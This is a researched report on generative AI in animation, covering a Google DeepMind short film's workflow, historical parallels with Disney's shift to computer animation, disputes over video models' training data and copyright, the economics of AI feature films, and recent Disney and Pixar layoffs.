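Connie He's short with Google DeepMind did this. Kearney's *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* describes a six-minute film about a woman called Ada whose neighbours are so noisy that she begins to hallucinate. The story came from He's flat during the pandemic. She told Beach (2026), in *Connie He Creates a New Animation Language with AI*, that she developed it as a side project for about a year and a half and took it through some 27 passes. According to San Francisco SIGGRAPH, 45 artists and researchers worked on the finished film.

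Text prompts didn't work. With a model that had learned Ada's design, they produced scenes that looked like her, but the movement was random and "often bizarre", according to Google's *How animators and AI researchers made ‘Dear Upstairs Neighbors’*. The team developed another process:

- Yingzong Xin, the production designer, painted Ada and the world around her. Researchers built tools for fine-tuning Google's Imagen and Veo models on the artwork, which means giving a trained model some further training on a few examples.
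- Animators made a rough version of the action, either by drawing it or by posing a 3D model.
- The fine-tuned models turned the rough version into painted-looking video that followed its movement. The team could adjust how closely.
- Everyone reviewed the shots daily. The researchers built tools for changing one area of a picture without generating the whole shot again.

The models still determined some details of the images. Ada's messy bun must always show in her outline and never cover her face. That is easy in a drawing, but no solid 3D object can do it from every angle. The fine-tuned Veo adjusted the shape of her hair as her head turned. In another shot, the researcher Erika Lu marked a spot where Ada needed more hair and had Veo fill in a tuft.

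| Who decides? | Computer animation | Video model with a text prompt | *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character design | Artists | Mostly the model | Artists |
| Movement and timing | Animators, with the program filling gaps between keys | Mostly the model | Animators |
| Brushwork and texture | Artists, through settings and painted surfaces | Mostly the model | The model, imitating the team's paintings |
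| How to fix a detail | Change the control responsible | Prompt again or edit the clip | Mark the area and regenerate it |

He described the process in much the same way in No Film School's *Exploring the Hybrid AI and Animation Workflow Behind This Standout Short*. She said the team "didn't rely on text prompting" because the story depended on performance and rhythm, and that saving time was never the goal. She also thought the film cost more to make this way than it would have with traditional animation, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

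She used AI to get the look she wanted. Foley (2026) reports in *From Pixar to DeepMind* that she sees AI as a "fresh box of paint" that could bring more variety to animation. Her claim that the style would have been impossible without AI is probably too strong, since painters made the 2017 feature *Loving Vincent* by producing some 65,000 frames in oils, though the work was gruelling. Her statement to No Film School that such experiments "would have been difficult before" is more plausible.

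This film is the best case for comparing AI with computer animation, because the animators still animated and got a new kind of picture out of it. It was also released like an ordinary film, with a premiere at the Tribeca festival in June 2026 and a one-week cinema run that qualified it for the Oscars (Lang, 2026, *2027 Oscars Short*).

It is not a typical case, though. He joined Google to make the film, and researchers there built new tools when a shot needed them. The Verge, in a review republished by techyes (2026), called the short "very much a commercial for Google's technology" and said the standard models would have given much less impressive results. He had the kind of partnership between artists and engineers that Mashrabov claimed Higgsfield had.

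Both camps' rules would also exclude the film. Manchester's ban would apply because a model altered the final image, and Higgsfield's contest would have rejected it because the team didn't generate its shots in Cinema Studio.

Fine-tuning also leaves the argument about training data unresolved. A few paintings can adapt Veo to reproduce Ada's appearance, but its ability to generate video came from earlier training on other material.

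### What happened to hand-drawn animators

Disney is the best-documented case of the earlier change, and it was brutal. The company's animation division had about 2,200 employees at its peak. Taipei Times (2005), reprinting a New York Times article, puts that peak in 1998, while an Associated Press report in Deseret News puts it in 1999. The main events came close together:

- In 2001, Disney began laying off animators and closing studios.
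- In April 2003, David Stainton, the head of feature animation, told more than 525 employees that the studio would stop making hand-drawn films for the foreseeable future.
- During 2003, Disney closed its studios in Paris and Tokyo and laid off 50 animators in Orlando.
- That summer, DreamWorks said *Sinbad* would be its last hand-drawn feature. Katzenberg told the New York Times that traditional stories in traditional animation were "likely a thing of the past", according to AnimeNation's *Dreamworks Exits 2D Animation Industry*.
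- On 12 January 2004, Disney closed the Orlando studio, which had made *Lilo & Stitch*, and cut about 258 jobs.

The Associated Press reported that this left 600 people in the division. In 2005, TIME put the remaining number at 725. By either count, about two-thirds or more of the jobs were gone. Disney had also cut animators' salaries by as much as 50%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney Expected to Close Florida Animation Unit* (2004).

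Disney did offer retraining. Stainton invited animators to a six-month "CG boot camp" and warned that there would be no place for people who didn't embrace the change. Computer Graphics World described an 18-month programme, which may have included time on the film after the first course. Half of the *Chicken Little* animation team came from hand-drawn work. *Making The Leap*, a conference talk about the retraining, says most of them had very little computer experience.

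That result covers only the people who got onto the film. According to MousePlanet, a Disney fan site, 13 traditional animators had to compete for the last six computer animation places, and some had finished their training six months before others. The Animation Guild trained 800 members in programs such as Photoshop and Maya. It also offered classes to hundreds of traditional artists whom studios later laid off, a guild official said in Animation World Network's *From Pencils to Pixels*.

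What happened to the Orlando staff depended heavily on their previous jobs. Recruiters from Pixar, DreamWorks and other studios went straight to Orlando to hire experienced animators. Tom Bancroft, who had worked there, compared it to "buying a Disney animator cheap" in Animation World Network's *Moving Forward in the Wake of Disney Orlando Closure*. Clean-up artists, who turned animators' rough drawings into finished lines, had far fewer options because computer-animated films have no lines to clean up. Some former staff left animation, and others started studios, one of which closed after five months.

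Computers weren't the only cause. Disney had hired more people than it could afford, partly while competing with DreamWorks for talent, which drove up salaries. Some of its hand-drawn films had also flopped. *Treasure Planet* cost about $140 million and earned $38 million in American cinemas. Audiences were choosing Pixar's films, and by TIME's count, nine of the ten highest-grossing animated films since 1995 were computer-animated. The textbook *Thinking Animation* argues that visual effects and video games had changed what people wanted to look at.

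So Disney's animators lost their jobs mostly because audiences preferred films that other people were making with different tools, and because their own studio was in poor shape, not because a machine could draw like them. Pixar's success contributed to the cuts, but they came before Catmull had any authority at Disney. After he took over there in 2006, he and John Lasseter brought back hand-drawn features with *The Princess and the Frog*, a revival that lasted for two films.

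The long-term effect on employment is harder to measure. The Animation Guild now represents more than 6,000 people, according to LightBox Expo's *The Animation Guild, IATSE Local 839*. This is good evidence that computers didn't end animation as a job. But the figure includes writers, technicians and production workers, many of whom were children in 2003, so it doesn't show whether a clean-up artist from Orlando found similar work.

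### Where the comparison holds

The move to computer animation met similar hostility. Traditional artists expected Glen Keane, who had animated Ariel and the Beast for Disney, to defend drawing. In April 2003 he invited about 50 colleagues to discuss the strengths of both methods, and a computer animation supervisor asked if he would give up the pencil to get everything he wanted on screen. Keane hesitated, then said "I'm in". Many traditional artists "thought that I had betrayed them", he told TIME, and many computer artists didn't trust him either. Some traditional artists refused to sit with the computer artists at lunch.

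Gutierrez would recognise most of this. But Keane's experience later improved, and he said the computer "forced me to be a better artist".

Advocates of generative AI sometimes read too much into stories of resistance to earlier tools. In KPBS's *What makes art human?*, Marc Biagi recalls that people hated the first computer graphics programs and said that using them wasn't really drawing. Many of those critics were wrong, but people also resist inventions that turn out to be useless, so the strength of the opposition doesn't show whether a new tool will be useful. Biagi himself says the good work that followed came from people who already knew art.

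That seems right about skills, since in both cases animators learned a new tool while still using the skills they had. Ryan worked out his *Chicken Little* performances as rough drawings on a tablet, then posed the digital skeleton to match. This went so well that Disney gave tablets to all the former hand-drawn animators. The *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* animators could also start in whatever program they knew best.

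New tools can also open animation to people who were shut out before. As a boy, Catmull wanted to be an animator and took every art class his school offered, but he concluded that he wasn't nearly good enough and couldn't find a school that taught animation. Computers gave him another way into films. Someone who can't draw but has a good idea for an AI short might reasonably see him as a predecessor.

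And both technologies made new pictures possible. Keane liked that a computer could give Rapunzel freckles, which he couldn't do convincingly by hand. He wanted strange, evolving paint textures. (Connie He, that is. Keane was happy with the freckles.)

### Where the comparison fails

The first difference is that a video model needs an enormous amount of existing footage, and many of the people who made that footage never chose to contribute it. Catmull's method for smoothing a cube works without any artist's pictures. He and his colleagues also published everything they did, first in New York and later at Lucasfilm and Pixar, so other people built on ideas that their inventors had chosen to share.

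An advocate can answer that artists also learn from each other. The *Chicken Little* crew studied a 1942 Goofy cartoon for its movement and the Disney artist Mary Blair for her lighting. But the crew still had to animate the film themselves, and Disney wasn't selling subscriptions to a tool that imitated Blair's work. The difference may or may not matter in law, but it plainly matters to artists. The objection had no real equivalent when Disney's animators were arguing about the move from pencils to computers.

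The amount of labour is another difference. When Disney gave up hand-drawn features, a critic mourning the decision in Times Higher Education's *Pen succumbs to power of pixel* still wrote that "skilled human animators" would make its future films with a different tool. Clean-up work disappeared, but computer-animated films needed modellers, riggers and lighting artists. Catmull told Cesium that it still takes basically as long to make a film as it ever did, although people can now make a cheap one much faster.

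Computers did speed up individual jobs. Ryan went from animating three or four feet of film a week on *Dinosaur* (under three seconds) to more than sixteen on *Chicken Little* (nearly eleven seconds), but he still did the animating himself. A video model working from a prompt does the modelling, posing, lighting and rendering together, which covers most of the new jobs that computer animation created as well as the old ones it left alone. Some new work will appear around the models, as it did for Google's researchers, but it would take a lot to replace the work the models do. There is no good reason to assume that generative AI will create enough new work just because computer animation did.

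Animators also have much less time to adapt now. Catmull's group at Lucasfilm once estimated that an animated feature would need about 100 Cray-1 supercomputers, at $10 million each, so they knew they had to wait. *Toy Story* came out 23 years after the digital hand. Animators could see the change coming, and a course in Maya remained useful for decades. But Katzenberg changed his mind about AI pictures within a couple of months, and Higgsfield replaced its version of Cinema Studio before its own contest was over. Spending eighteen months on retraining would be risky at that pace.

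The last difference is who makes the small decisions, which depends on how people use the software. Keane complained in 2005 that the computer "tempts you with the easy choices". After designing half a face, he could push a button and get a perfectly symmetrical whole one, but he thought beauty needed some strangeness. Catmull has similarly said that motion capture, which records a performer's movements, misses subtle signals that a great animator notices and puts in.

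A text prompt does much more than Keane's button. It generates both halves of the face, the performance and the room, and the filmmaker has to notice what is wrong with them afterwards. Connie He's team avoided most of that by animating the shots first, at considerable expense. Entrants to Catmull's contest could also animate a character in Blender and use AI for the final look, or type a sentence and keep the best result. Higgsfield made the project histories of eligible films public, so it should be possible to count how many used each method, but no such count has turned up.

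## Were the models built on artists' work without permission?

The models were probably built on artists' work without permission, at least as most animators would understand the word. Contest entrants could use any model on Higgsfield's platform, including ByteDance's Seedance and Google's Veo, according to Creative Bloq. Neither company has published a list of the works it trained on. Google has confirmed that it uses YouTube videos, whose uploaders accepted YouTube's terms but may not have known about this use. ByteDance has disclosed less, and film studios accuse it of training on their films and series without asking.

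### What ByteDance and Google have disclosed

ByteDance was most open about the first version of Seedance. ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 1.0* (2025) says the team prioritised "ethically and legally sourced content" from "public and licensed repositories", with animation among the genres, but it doesn't name the repositories. "Public" is also ambiguous, because a video that anyone can watch is usually still under copyright.

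The researchers wrote that software cut long videos into clips of at most 12 seconds, then looked for logos, watermarks and subtitles and cropped the frames to remove them. This makes technical sense, because a model trained on watermarked footage may learn to draw watermarks. But a watermark often shows who owns a video, and people who pay for stock footage normally get a copy without one. The cropping doesn't prove that ByteDance took anything without a licence, since licensed television footage can carry a channel logo, but it is a reason to question the phrase "legally sourced".

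The paper on a later version, ByteDance Seed's *Seedance 2.0* (2026), goes straight from its introduction to test results. In a video-editing test, the researchers reported that the model gave more accurate results than its rivals for "well-known IP references". IP means intellectual property, so this presumably meant famous characters. The paper dates from April 2026, two months after the studios' lawyers complained about Seedance and famous characters.

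Google's official description is even shorter. The *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists the training data as "audio, video, and image data", which rules out very little. The longer *Veo 3 Tech Report* adds that the developers removed near-duplicates to make Veo less likely to reproduce particular training examples. This precaution is useful, but it doesn't show artists whose videos remained. When Google DeepMind (2026) released a cheaper version, Veo 3.1 Lite, in April, it referred readers to the Veo 3 card.

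Google confirmed that it trains AI models on a subset of YouTube's roughly 20 billion videos, according to CNBC's *Creators say they didn’t know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025). An unnamed source told CNBC that the models included Veo 3. Even one per cent of the catalogue would be 200 million videos. Google said it honours its agreements with creators, but creators can't opt out of its training, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’*.

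Anyone who uploads a video to YouTube gives the company a broad licence to use it. An animator who posted a showreel in 2012 therefore granted that licence, but could hardly have foreseen Veo. If somebody else uploaded the animator's film, the terms don't show that the animator gave permission.

A California law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains copyrighted material, according to CADE Project's *California implements training data transparency rules for generative AI systems*. No such summary for Seedance or Veo has turned up. Even a published summary might not help an individual artist much, because the law doesn't require a full list of the works.

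### What the studios alleged about Seedance

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026, and a realistic clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise went viral. Hollywood lawyers sent letters within days. Disney accused ByteDance of keeping a pirate library of its characters and called this a virtual "smash-and-grab", according to The Decoder's *Bytedance restricts Seedance after Disney threatens legal action over IP violations*. Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had trained the model on the studio's material and called this "a deliberate design choice", ArcaMax reported.

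On 20 February the Motion Picture Association, which represents the major studios, sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter over Seedance 2.0. It was the association's first such letter to a major AI firm, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026). The letter's examples included videos of SpongeBob SquarePants and a recreated scene from *Stranger Things*.

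Paramount's lawyers objected both to ByteDance training on the studio's work and to videos that resembled that work. People often treat these two complaints as one. The lawyers called the training "self-evident" in the letter quoted in TheWrap's *Paramount Insists ByteDance Stop Use of Copyrighted Material to Train AI Models*.

That is a bit too strong. A model can't draw SpongeBob from his name alone unless it has learned from pictures of him, but those could have come from fan art, photographs of toys or episodes of the show. Seedance 2.0 also accepts up to nine images and three video clips as references, so a user may have supplied the character. The studios' inference is still good when the prompt contained only text, but a viral clip without its prompt is weaker evidence.

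ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and was strengthening its safeguards, but gave no specifics. In its reported response, the company addressed what users could generate but not the accusation about training.

The Motion Picture Association and ByteDance reached an agreement on 17 August, while the Higgsfield contest was open. Los Angeles Times' *Hollywood strikes first AI copyright truce with ByteDance* (2026) reported that this was the association's first agreement with an AI company, and that it declined to share the specific guardrails. In the statements published in TV Technology's *MPA, ByteDance Reach AI Copyright Protection Deal*, both sides talked about guardrails and safeguards, but neither mentioned removing works from the training data or paying for them. The agreement may well make it harder to generate characters such as SpongeBob, but nothing the two sides have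 published would help an animator who objects to the training.

ByteDance also faces a lawsuit over how it trained models such as MagicVideo, an older video model than Seedance. In early October a federal judge ruled that the company must answer claims that it scraped YouTube videos to train them, according to MediaPost's *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026). The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true.

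### Is it lawful to train on copyrighted work?

To train a model, a developer normally has to copy the works. In the United States, copying a protected work requires permission unless an exception applies, and AI companies mostly rely on the exception called fair use. Courts decide fair use by weighing four things:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it produces something new
- the kind of work copied
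- how much of it the developer took
- the effect on the market for the original

Developers tend to do well on the first point. The last is probably the best one for artists.

The best-known rulings concern text, and their outcomes differ. In February 2025 a court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw, a competing service. The judge found strong circumstantial evidence that 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, its short summaries of legal points, had been copied. According to Jenner & Block's *Court decides that use of copyrighted works in AI training is not*, the court had declined to settle the fair use question two years earlier. Ross's tool found existing legal opinions and didn't generate new text, so the case is an imperfect guide to video models.

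In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could train its AI on books it had legally bought (Wallis, 2025). He treated the company's library of pirated books differently, and Anthropic later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. So how a developer got its copies can matter even if a court accepts how it used them.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in another case about books, but mainly because the authors had brought too little evidence. Chhabria thought a model could harm writers by flooding the market with competing work, even if none of it copied a particular book. Alsup had rejected much the same argument, comparing it to a complaint that schools teach children to write. Chhabria's view would help an animator who could show that generated clips had replaced paid commissions.

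In a pre-publication report in May 2025, the US Copyright Office said it expected some training of AI models on copyrighted works to be fair use and some not. It was most doubtful that fair use would cover commercial developers who copy huge numbers of works to make material that competes with the originals, especially when the developers got the works illegally. Courts can consider the Office's opinion but don't have to follow it.

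For pictures and video, the case to watch is Disney and Universal's lawsuit against Midjourney, an AI image company that also makes video. They sued in a California federal court in June 2025, and the court later combined their case with one from Warner Bros. Midjourney mainly defends its training as fair use, according to Olshan's *The Future of Copyrights and AI*. The court had not ruled on that defence by late November 2026.

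The studios should at least find out what the training data contained. On 29 September a magistrate judge approved a procedure, agreed by both sides, that requires Midjourney to copy all the image and video data behind versions 4 to 8 of its models into storage that the studios' lawyers control (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026). The public may not see any of it. Midjourney also wanted information about the studios' own use of AI, but the court rejected most of its broader requests, according to the law firm Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*.

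Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery have also sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. A group of artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and others in 2023, and a judge let their main copyright claims go ahead the following year. None of these suits is about Seedance or Veo, so even a clear ruling would not settle how ByteDance and Google got their data.

### When does a generated clip copy a protected work?

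Whether a model was trained lawfully does not determine whether a clip it produces infringes copyright. A court would ask whether the clip took protected material from an earlier work and whether the two are substantially similar.

On this question, copyright law favours studios over most individual artists because it protects a character such as Spider-Man but not a style. If a video model imitates the way a freelancer draws hands and shadows without copying a particular picture, the freelancer probably has no claim over the clip, and any claim would have to be about how the model was trained.

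Image generators sometimes produce characters that users didn't ask for. The studios' complaint against Midjourney includes a picture of Spider-Man allegedly generated from the prompt "Superhero fight scene", according to *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Midjourney responds that its users, if anyone, are the infringers. Its terms forbid infringement, and it argues that it can't tell which users have a legitimate reason to make a picture of a famous character. It also noted that dozens of its subscribers have Disney and Universal email addresses, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs Midjourney takes its next steps as Midjourney responds* (2025).

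The argument gained support in March 2026, when the Supreme Court limited internet providers' liability for what their customers copy. In July, Midjourney asked the court hearing the studios' case to drop the claims that it had contributed to its users' infringement. The studios replied that the ruling doesn't protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). At a hearing on 23 November, the judge seemed inclined to let the studios pursue the claims but did not rule (Clough, 2026, *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit*). The claims about training would survive even if Midjourney won this point.

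Higgsfield dealt with the risk by banning other people's characters from the festival and making entrants responsible for any claims. That is reasonable for Spider-Man, but much less so for an obscure character from a short film that the model was trained on and the entrant has never seen.

### What would an entrant own?

Higgsfield told entrants that all copyright in their films "remain with you, the author". But entrants could keep only the rights the law gave them, and US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in March 2025, in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

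That case didn't settle how much a person has to do. The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that, with the tools then available, prompts alone don't give a user enough control over the result, even if the user revises them many times. The Office had already refused to register an AI image by Jason Allen because he wouldn't exclude the generated parts from his claim. Allen, who said he had used at least 624 prompts, took the refusal to court in 2024.

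The Office will protect what a person adds, including a creative arrangement of generated material. For example, a filmmaker might generate 300 clips from text prompts, choose forty, cut them into a film of three minutes and twenty seconds, and make the titles by hand.

| Part of the film | Would the filmmaker own the copyright? |
|---|---|
| Each generated clip | Probably not |
| The AI-generated music and voices | Probably not |
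| The choice and order of the clips | Probably, if the choices are creative enough |
| Hand-drawn title cards | Yes for original artwork, but not for the film's name |
| A script that the filmmaker wrote | Yes |

The closest precedent is *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic that Kris Kashtanova made with Midjourney. In 2023 the U.S. Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement of the pictures, but not the pictures themselves.

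The filmmaker could therefore probably stop someone from uploading the whole film, but not from using one five-second clip in an advertisement. The heroine's appearance is a bigger problem, especially for a filmmaker hoping to start a franchise. If it came entirely from a prompt, somebody else could probably put her in another film.

More work by hand would strengthen a copyright claim. If the filmmaker drew the heroine first and used the drawing as a reference, copyright should cover whatever parts of the drawing remain recognisable in the clips. Connie He's team, who painted the designs and animated the action before using AI, would have a much stronger claim than someone who only typed prompts. The festival's sound rule pushed entrants towards weaker claims by barring them from using music they had composed themselves.

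Entrants must also keep their prompts and project files for at least 24 months in case Higgsfield asks for them. Those records could help a filmmaker prove which parts a person made, but they would also show how much came from the model.

### Would a licensed model settle the argument?

Some companies say they have trained video models on licensed work. Moonvalley, an AI company, says it trained Marey, a model it released in 2025, only on footage it had licensed. Adobe says it trained its Firefly video model on licensed and public-domain material.

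In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the pictures used to train Adobe's earlier Firefly image model were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney. They came from Adobe's own stock library. If Midjourney's training turns out to have been unlawful, a small part of Firefly's training data came from an unlawfully trained model, even though Firefly was sold as the clean alternative.

Animation studios have tried this approach on a small scale. Asteria, a studio that works with Moonvalley, made an animated music video for the singer Cuco using AI adapted to drawings by the illustrator Paul Flores. An artist's informed agreement to a specific use is about the strongest form of consent in this field. As with Connie He's film, though, it still matters what the underlying model was trained on.

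A fair use ruling would mean only that AI companies didn't legally need artists' permission, so it wouldn't satisfy an artist who wanted to be asked.

A victory for the studios might not satisfy animators either. Under US law, the employer usually counts as the author of work that employees make as part of their jobs. "Licensed" training data is therefore data whose copyright owner agreed to its use, and at a big studio that owner is rarely the artist. If Disney licensed its old films for training, the animators who drew them would normally have no say and no automatic right to a share of the money, and the union contracts give them no right to refuse.

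There is also a respectable argument that requiring licences for everything could leave the technology in the hands of a few very large companies. Disney has a century of films and Google has YouTube, while a small developer would have to buy what it needed. The concern is real, but it doesn't explain why the burden of preventing this should fall on artists.

At a large studio, a licensed model might also threaten more jobs than an unlicensed one, because the lawyers who worry about using Seedance would have far less reason to object to it.

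## Can AI films replace animators' work, and are jobs being lost?

A small team can now make a feature-length film with generative AI, but the best-known example, Higgsfield's *Hell Grind*, is a poor substitute for what an animation studio makes. The United States is losing animation jobs, but most of the losses with a known cause came from something other than AI.

### What it took to make *Hell Grind*

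Higgsfield says 15 people made the 95-minute film in 14 days for less than $500,000, of which $400,000 went on computing. The company gave these figures in a press release, which The Philippine Herald ran as *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*. Mashrabov repeated most of them on LinkedIn, and the Wall Street Journal published similar ones after interviewing Higgsfield's staff. Many outlets carry the figures, but they all seem to come from the company, and nobody outside it has published any accounts.

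Fifteen people working for 14 days makes 210 person-days. Spread over 95 minutes, $500,000 is about $5,300 for each finished minute.

The 210 person-days leave out the writing, and perhaps some of the editing and sound. Mashrabov told Screen Daily that the filmmakers had developed the idea and script over several years. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The A.V. Club, he wrote that the team made the film in 14 days, but the press release refers more narrowly to a "14-day generation window".

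The team worked mostly in Almaty, Kazakhstan, writing prompts that were often about 3,000 words long. According to Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film*, they specified the camera, lens and lighting, and even had to specify gravity, with phrases such as "no floating props". Each prompt produced about 15 seconds of video. For the first 25 minutes of the film, the team generated 16,181 clips and used 253 shots.

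Making 25 minutes of film took roughly 67 hours of footage, with an average shot of just under six seconds. Mashrabov admitted that the process had "a feeling of a slot machine" and that some shots with several characters took hundreds of attempts. This sounds like real work, though closer to a film editor's job than an animator's.

This is also why computing took four-fifths of the budget. If the rest of the film needed clips at the same rate, the team generated about 61,500 clips at about $6.50 each. At most $100,000 was left for everything else, so even if all of it went to the crew, they earned less than $480 per person-day.

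### What the comparison with studio films omits

Mashrabov estimates that a comparable traditional film would cost about $50 million, a hundred times as much. The gap in labour looks even larger. An employee told Cartoon Brew (*After A $1.2 Billion Box Office Year (So Far), Pixar Hit*, 2026) that Pixar will now limit each film to 16,500 person-weeks. *Hell Grind* took 210 person-days, or 42 five-day person-weeks, so Pixar's limit is about 390 times higher.

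But Pixar's total presumably includes a lot that Higgsfield's leaves out. Pixar's software engineers are on its payroll, whereas Higgsfield's 210 person-days don't include the engineers who built Seedance 2.0, one of the models the team used, or the people who made its training data. It is also unclear whether the $400,000 is what a customer would have paid for the computing or what it cost Higgsfield, which owns the platform.

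The $50 million figure also rests on the assumption that the only alternative was an expensive film. The Los Angeles Times reported that *Obsession*, a horror film by the YouTuber Curry Barker, cost less than $1 million and was a hit in American cinemas that same month. An action fantasy full of demons would cost more to shoot, but a filmmaker with $500,000 has other options.

The biggest omission is quality.

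### What reviewers thought of it

Barlow (2026) saw the film in a London hotel as Higgsfield's guest and wrote about it for TechRadar in *I watched a 90-minute AI movie made in just two weeks*. He liked the fights and thought the story mostly held together, but his complaint was with the people on screen. Nothing looked real to him, the cast resembled famous actors he couldn't quite place, and one character facing death blurted out "Cool!" He concluded that Hollywood didn't need to panic yet.

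JoBlo's *We Saw a Full-Length AI-Generated Feature at Cannes* (2026) was harsher. The site's editor found the film "tedious", with jittery motion, fights that had no weight and a character whose accent briefly became British. He said he was already sceptical of AI features.

Both complained about the dialogue, although people were supposed to have written the script. JoBlo's editor suspected that the Kazakh filmmakers had used AI to write or translate some of it, while Higgsfield's communications lead told Screen Daily that the script was human-driven. Either way, better video models wouldn't have fixed the dialogue.

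Chuck Russell, the director of *The Mask*, had the most enthusiastic reaction. He called himself a fan after seeing early footage and found the characters charming. His company has a partnership with Higgsfield.

The film was screened at the Cannes trade market, not the festival, and the screening adds nothing to its credentials. According to Landymore in *Cannes Film Festival Says the Wall Street Journal Is Wrong*, the market has no meaningful selection process and will show any film whose makers pay enough.

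*Hell Grind* also isn't obviously animation. It imitates live action, although JoBlo's editor thought it looked like a long scene from a video game. It most directly did without actors, camera crews and effects artists. Some effects artists are animators, but the film doesn't show whether AI could animate a character like Woody for a whole feature. The closest example is Connie He's short, which animators still animated.

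Two critics are a small sample, and both knew how the film was made. JoBlo's editor admitted that he might have been fooled at first glance if he hadn't known. A proper test would show the same clip to two groups and tell only one of them that it came from AI. No such experiment from 2025 or 2026 on animated films has turned up, nor has any survey of how audiences rate animation with an AI label. So it is unclear whether the label itself would put people off a good film.

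### A prize-winning film for €5,000

Nikolay Shestak's *The First Honest Day*, the 20-minute film that won him $450,000 in Astana, is a better advertisement for AI film-making. In it, people wake up to find their faces changing to show how they treat others, and a television presenter tries to work out what has happened.

Shestak estimated that he spent about €5,000 on subscriptions and on regenerating shots, according to Qazinform's *Astana AI Film Festival*. That is €250 a minute, a small fraction of what *Hell Grind* cost. The estimate excludes his own time, which was probably the main expense.

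He started each shot with a still picture, chose the angle and lighting, and then decided what should move, such as a passing car or a woman with an umbrella. He reused the same audio sample to keep a character's voice consistent. He also talked through practical details with an AI model, including how anyone would unlock a phone that no longer recognised them.

Shestak had never been to New York, where the film takes place. He asked two Americans at the festival whether they could tell. They said the city was convincing, but a few lines of dialogue didn't sound American.

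For the last shot, he tried several generated children's faces, then realised he wanted his nephew's expression and cast him. He also put himself and his mother in the film. The rules of the contest Catmull judged would have disqualified it for showing real people. *Hell Grind* might have been disqualified too, since Mashrabov told Barlow that its hero was modelled on a Higgsfield employee.

The Astana prize shows that a jury preferred Shestak's film to the other AI films, but the jury had no hand-made films to compare it with. The two jurors The Korea Times named were Audrey Azoulay, a former head of UNESCO, and the investor Balaji Srinivasan. The organisers, like Higgsfield, wanted AI film-making to succeed, and they had set aside another $1 million to support AI teams and film production in Kazakhstan.

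Mikhail Kumarov, one of the directors of *Hell Grind*, thinks that "the future is one person making a whole film", as a manga artist makes a comic. Successful manga artists tend to have assistants, though. Shestak has come close to making a whole film alone.

He may not have put anybody out of work, though. He couldn't have hired a crew and recreated New York with €5,000, so without AI there would probably have been no film and no jobs on it. The risk to animators comes mainly from companies that already employ them and might decide to employ fewer.

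### The cuts at Disney and Pixar

Disney made several rounds of cuts in 2026, and people often attach a figure for the whole company to Pixar, or the reverse.

| Date | Where | Jobs cut | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Pixar | 75 | Press reports |
| May 2024 | Pixar | About 175, or 14% of staff | A person familiar with the cuts |
| April 2026 | All of Disney | About 1,000 | Press reports |
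| July 2026 | All of Disney, including Pixar | "Several hundred" | Disney |
| July 2026 | Pixar | 108 | Pixar's official notice |

The reported number of Pixar layoffs in July fell as better information came out. On 21 July, a source told Taylor (2026), in *Disney Lays Off Hundreds of Staffers, Pixar Hit Hard*, that the studio was losing 150 people. SFist's *Pixar Announces Large Round of Layoffs as Disney Moves to Cut Hundreds* (2026) later reported about 116, which Disney had not confirmed. The official notice, which employers must file with the state before large layoffs, listed 108 at the Emeryville headquarters.

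Those 108 jobs included editors, technical directors and software engineers, according to *Pixar hit hardest as Disney layoffs eliminate 108 jobs at animation studio* (Chowdhury, 2026). Most of those affected were due to leave in September, with others leaving through to January. Technical directors at animation studios typically build rigs, effects or software tools, so the cuts went beyond office staff.

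Pixar also said in the notice that no union represented any of them, so the Animation Guild's weak AI clauses would not have helped them.

### What caused them

Pixar cut jobs in 2024 because it was giving up on original series for streaming, according to Reuters' *Disney's Pixar Animation to lay off about 14% of workforce* (2024). Jim Morris, the studio's president, explained the change in a memo to staff. Disney was also trying to cut $7.5 billion from its annual costs and had eliminated more than 8,000 jobs in the process, according to Fortune (2024). Neither account attributes the cuts to AI.

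The cause of the July 2026 cuts is less clear. One insider partly blamed *Hoppers*, which by Chowdhury's figures earned $389.5 million on a production budget of $150 million. She cites the usual rule that a film breaks even at two to two and a half times its budget, or $300 million to $375 million in this case, so by her figures *Hoppers* passed that point. Cartoon Brew put the film's earnings at only $223.5 million, which would make it a loss, so the insider's explanation depends on which figure is right. *Elio*, from the year before, is much easier to blame because it earned $154 million and cost at least $150 million.

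Disney had also been making fewer films and series for about three years, with fewer going straight to streaming, according to Dnews' *Εκατοντάδες απολύσεις από τη Disney* (2026), a Greek summary of Variety's reporting. Lower output reduces the number of people a studio needs, whether or not it uses AI. Artvoice's *Disney Is Cutting Several Hundred Jobs Tuesday* (2026) adds that Pixar had cancelled a second series and was turning it into a feature for 2028.

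Animators are most likely to worry about Pixar's new limit of 16,500 person-weeks of labour per film. Earlier films took between 18,500 and more than 20,000, so each film will have to be made with at least 11% less work. Pixar staff told Cartoon Brew that the studio calls the new schedule "long and lean", but they didn't say where the savings would come from. They could come from simpler films, fewer rewrites, longer hours or AI.

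None of the reports on the July cuts names AI as a cause. AI may still have contributed, because companies rarely itemise their reasons, and Josh D'Amaro, who became Disney's chief executive in 2026, had told staff in April that he wanted a "technologically-enabled workforce". But the evidence for the other causes is much stronger.

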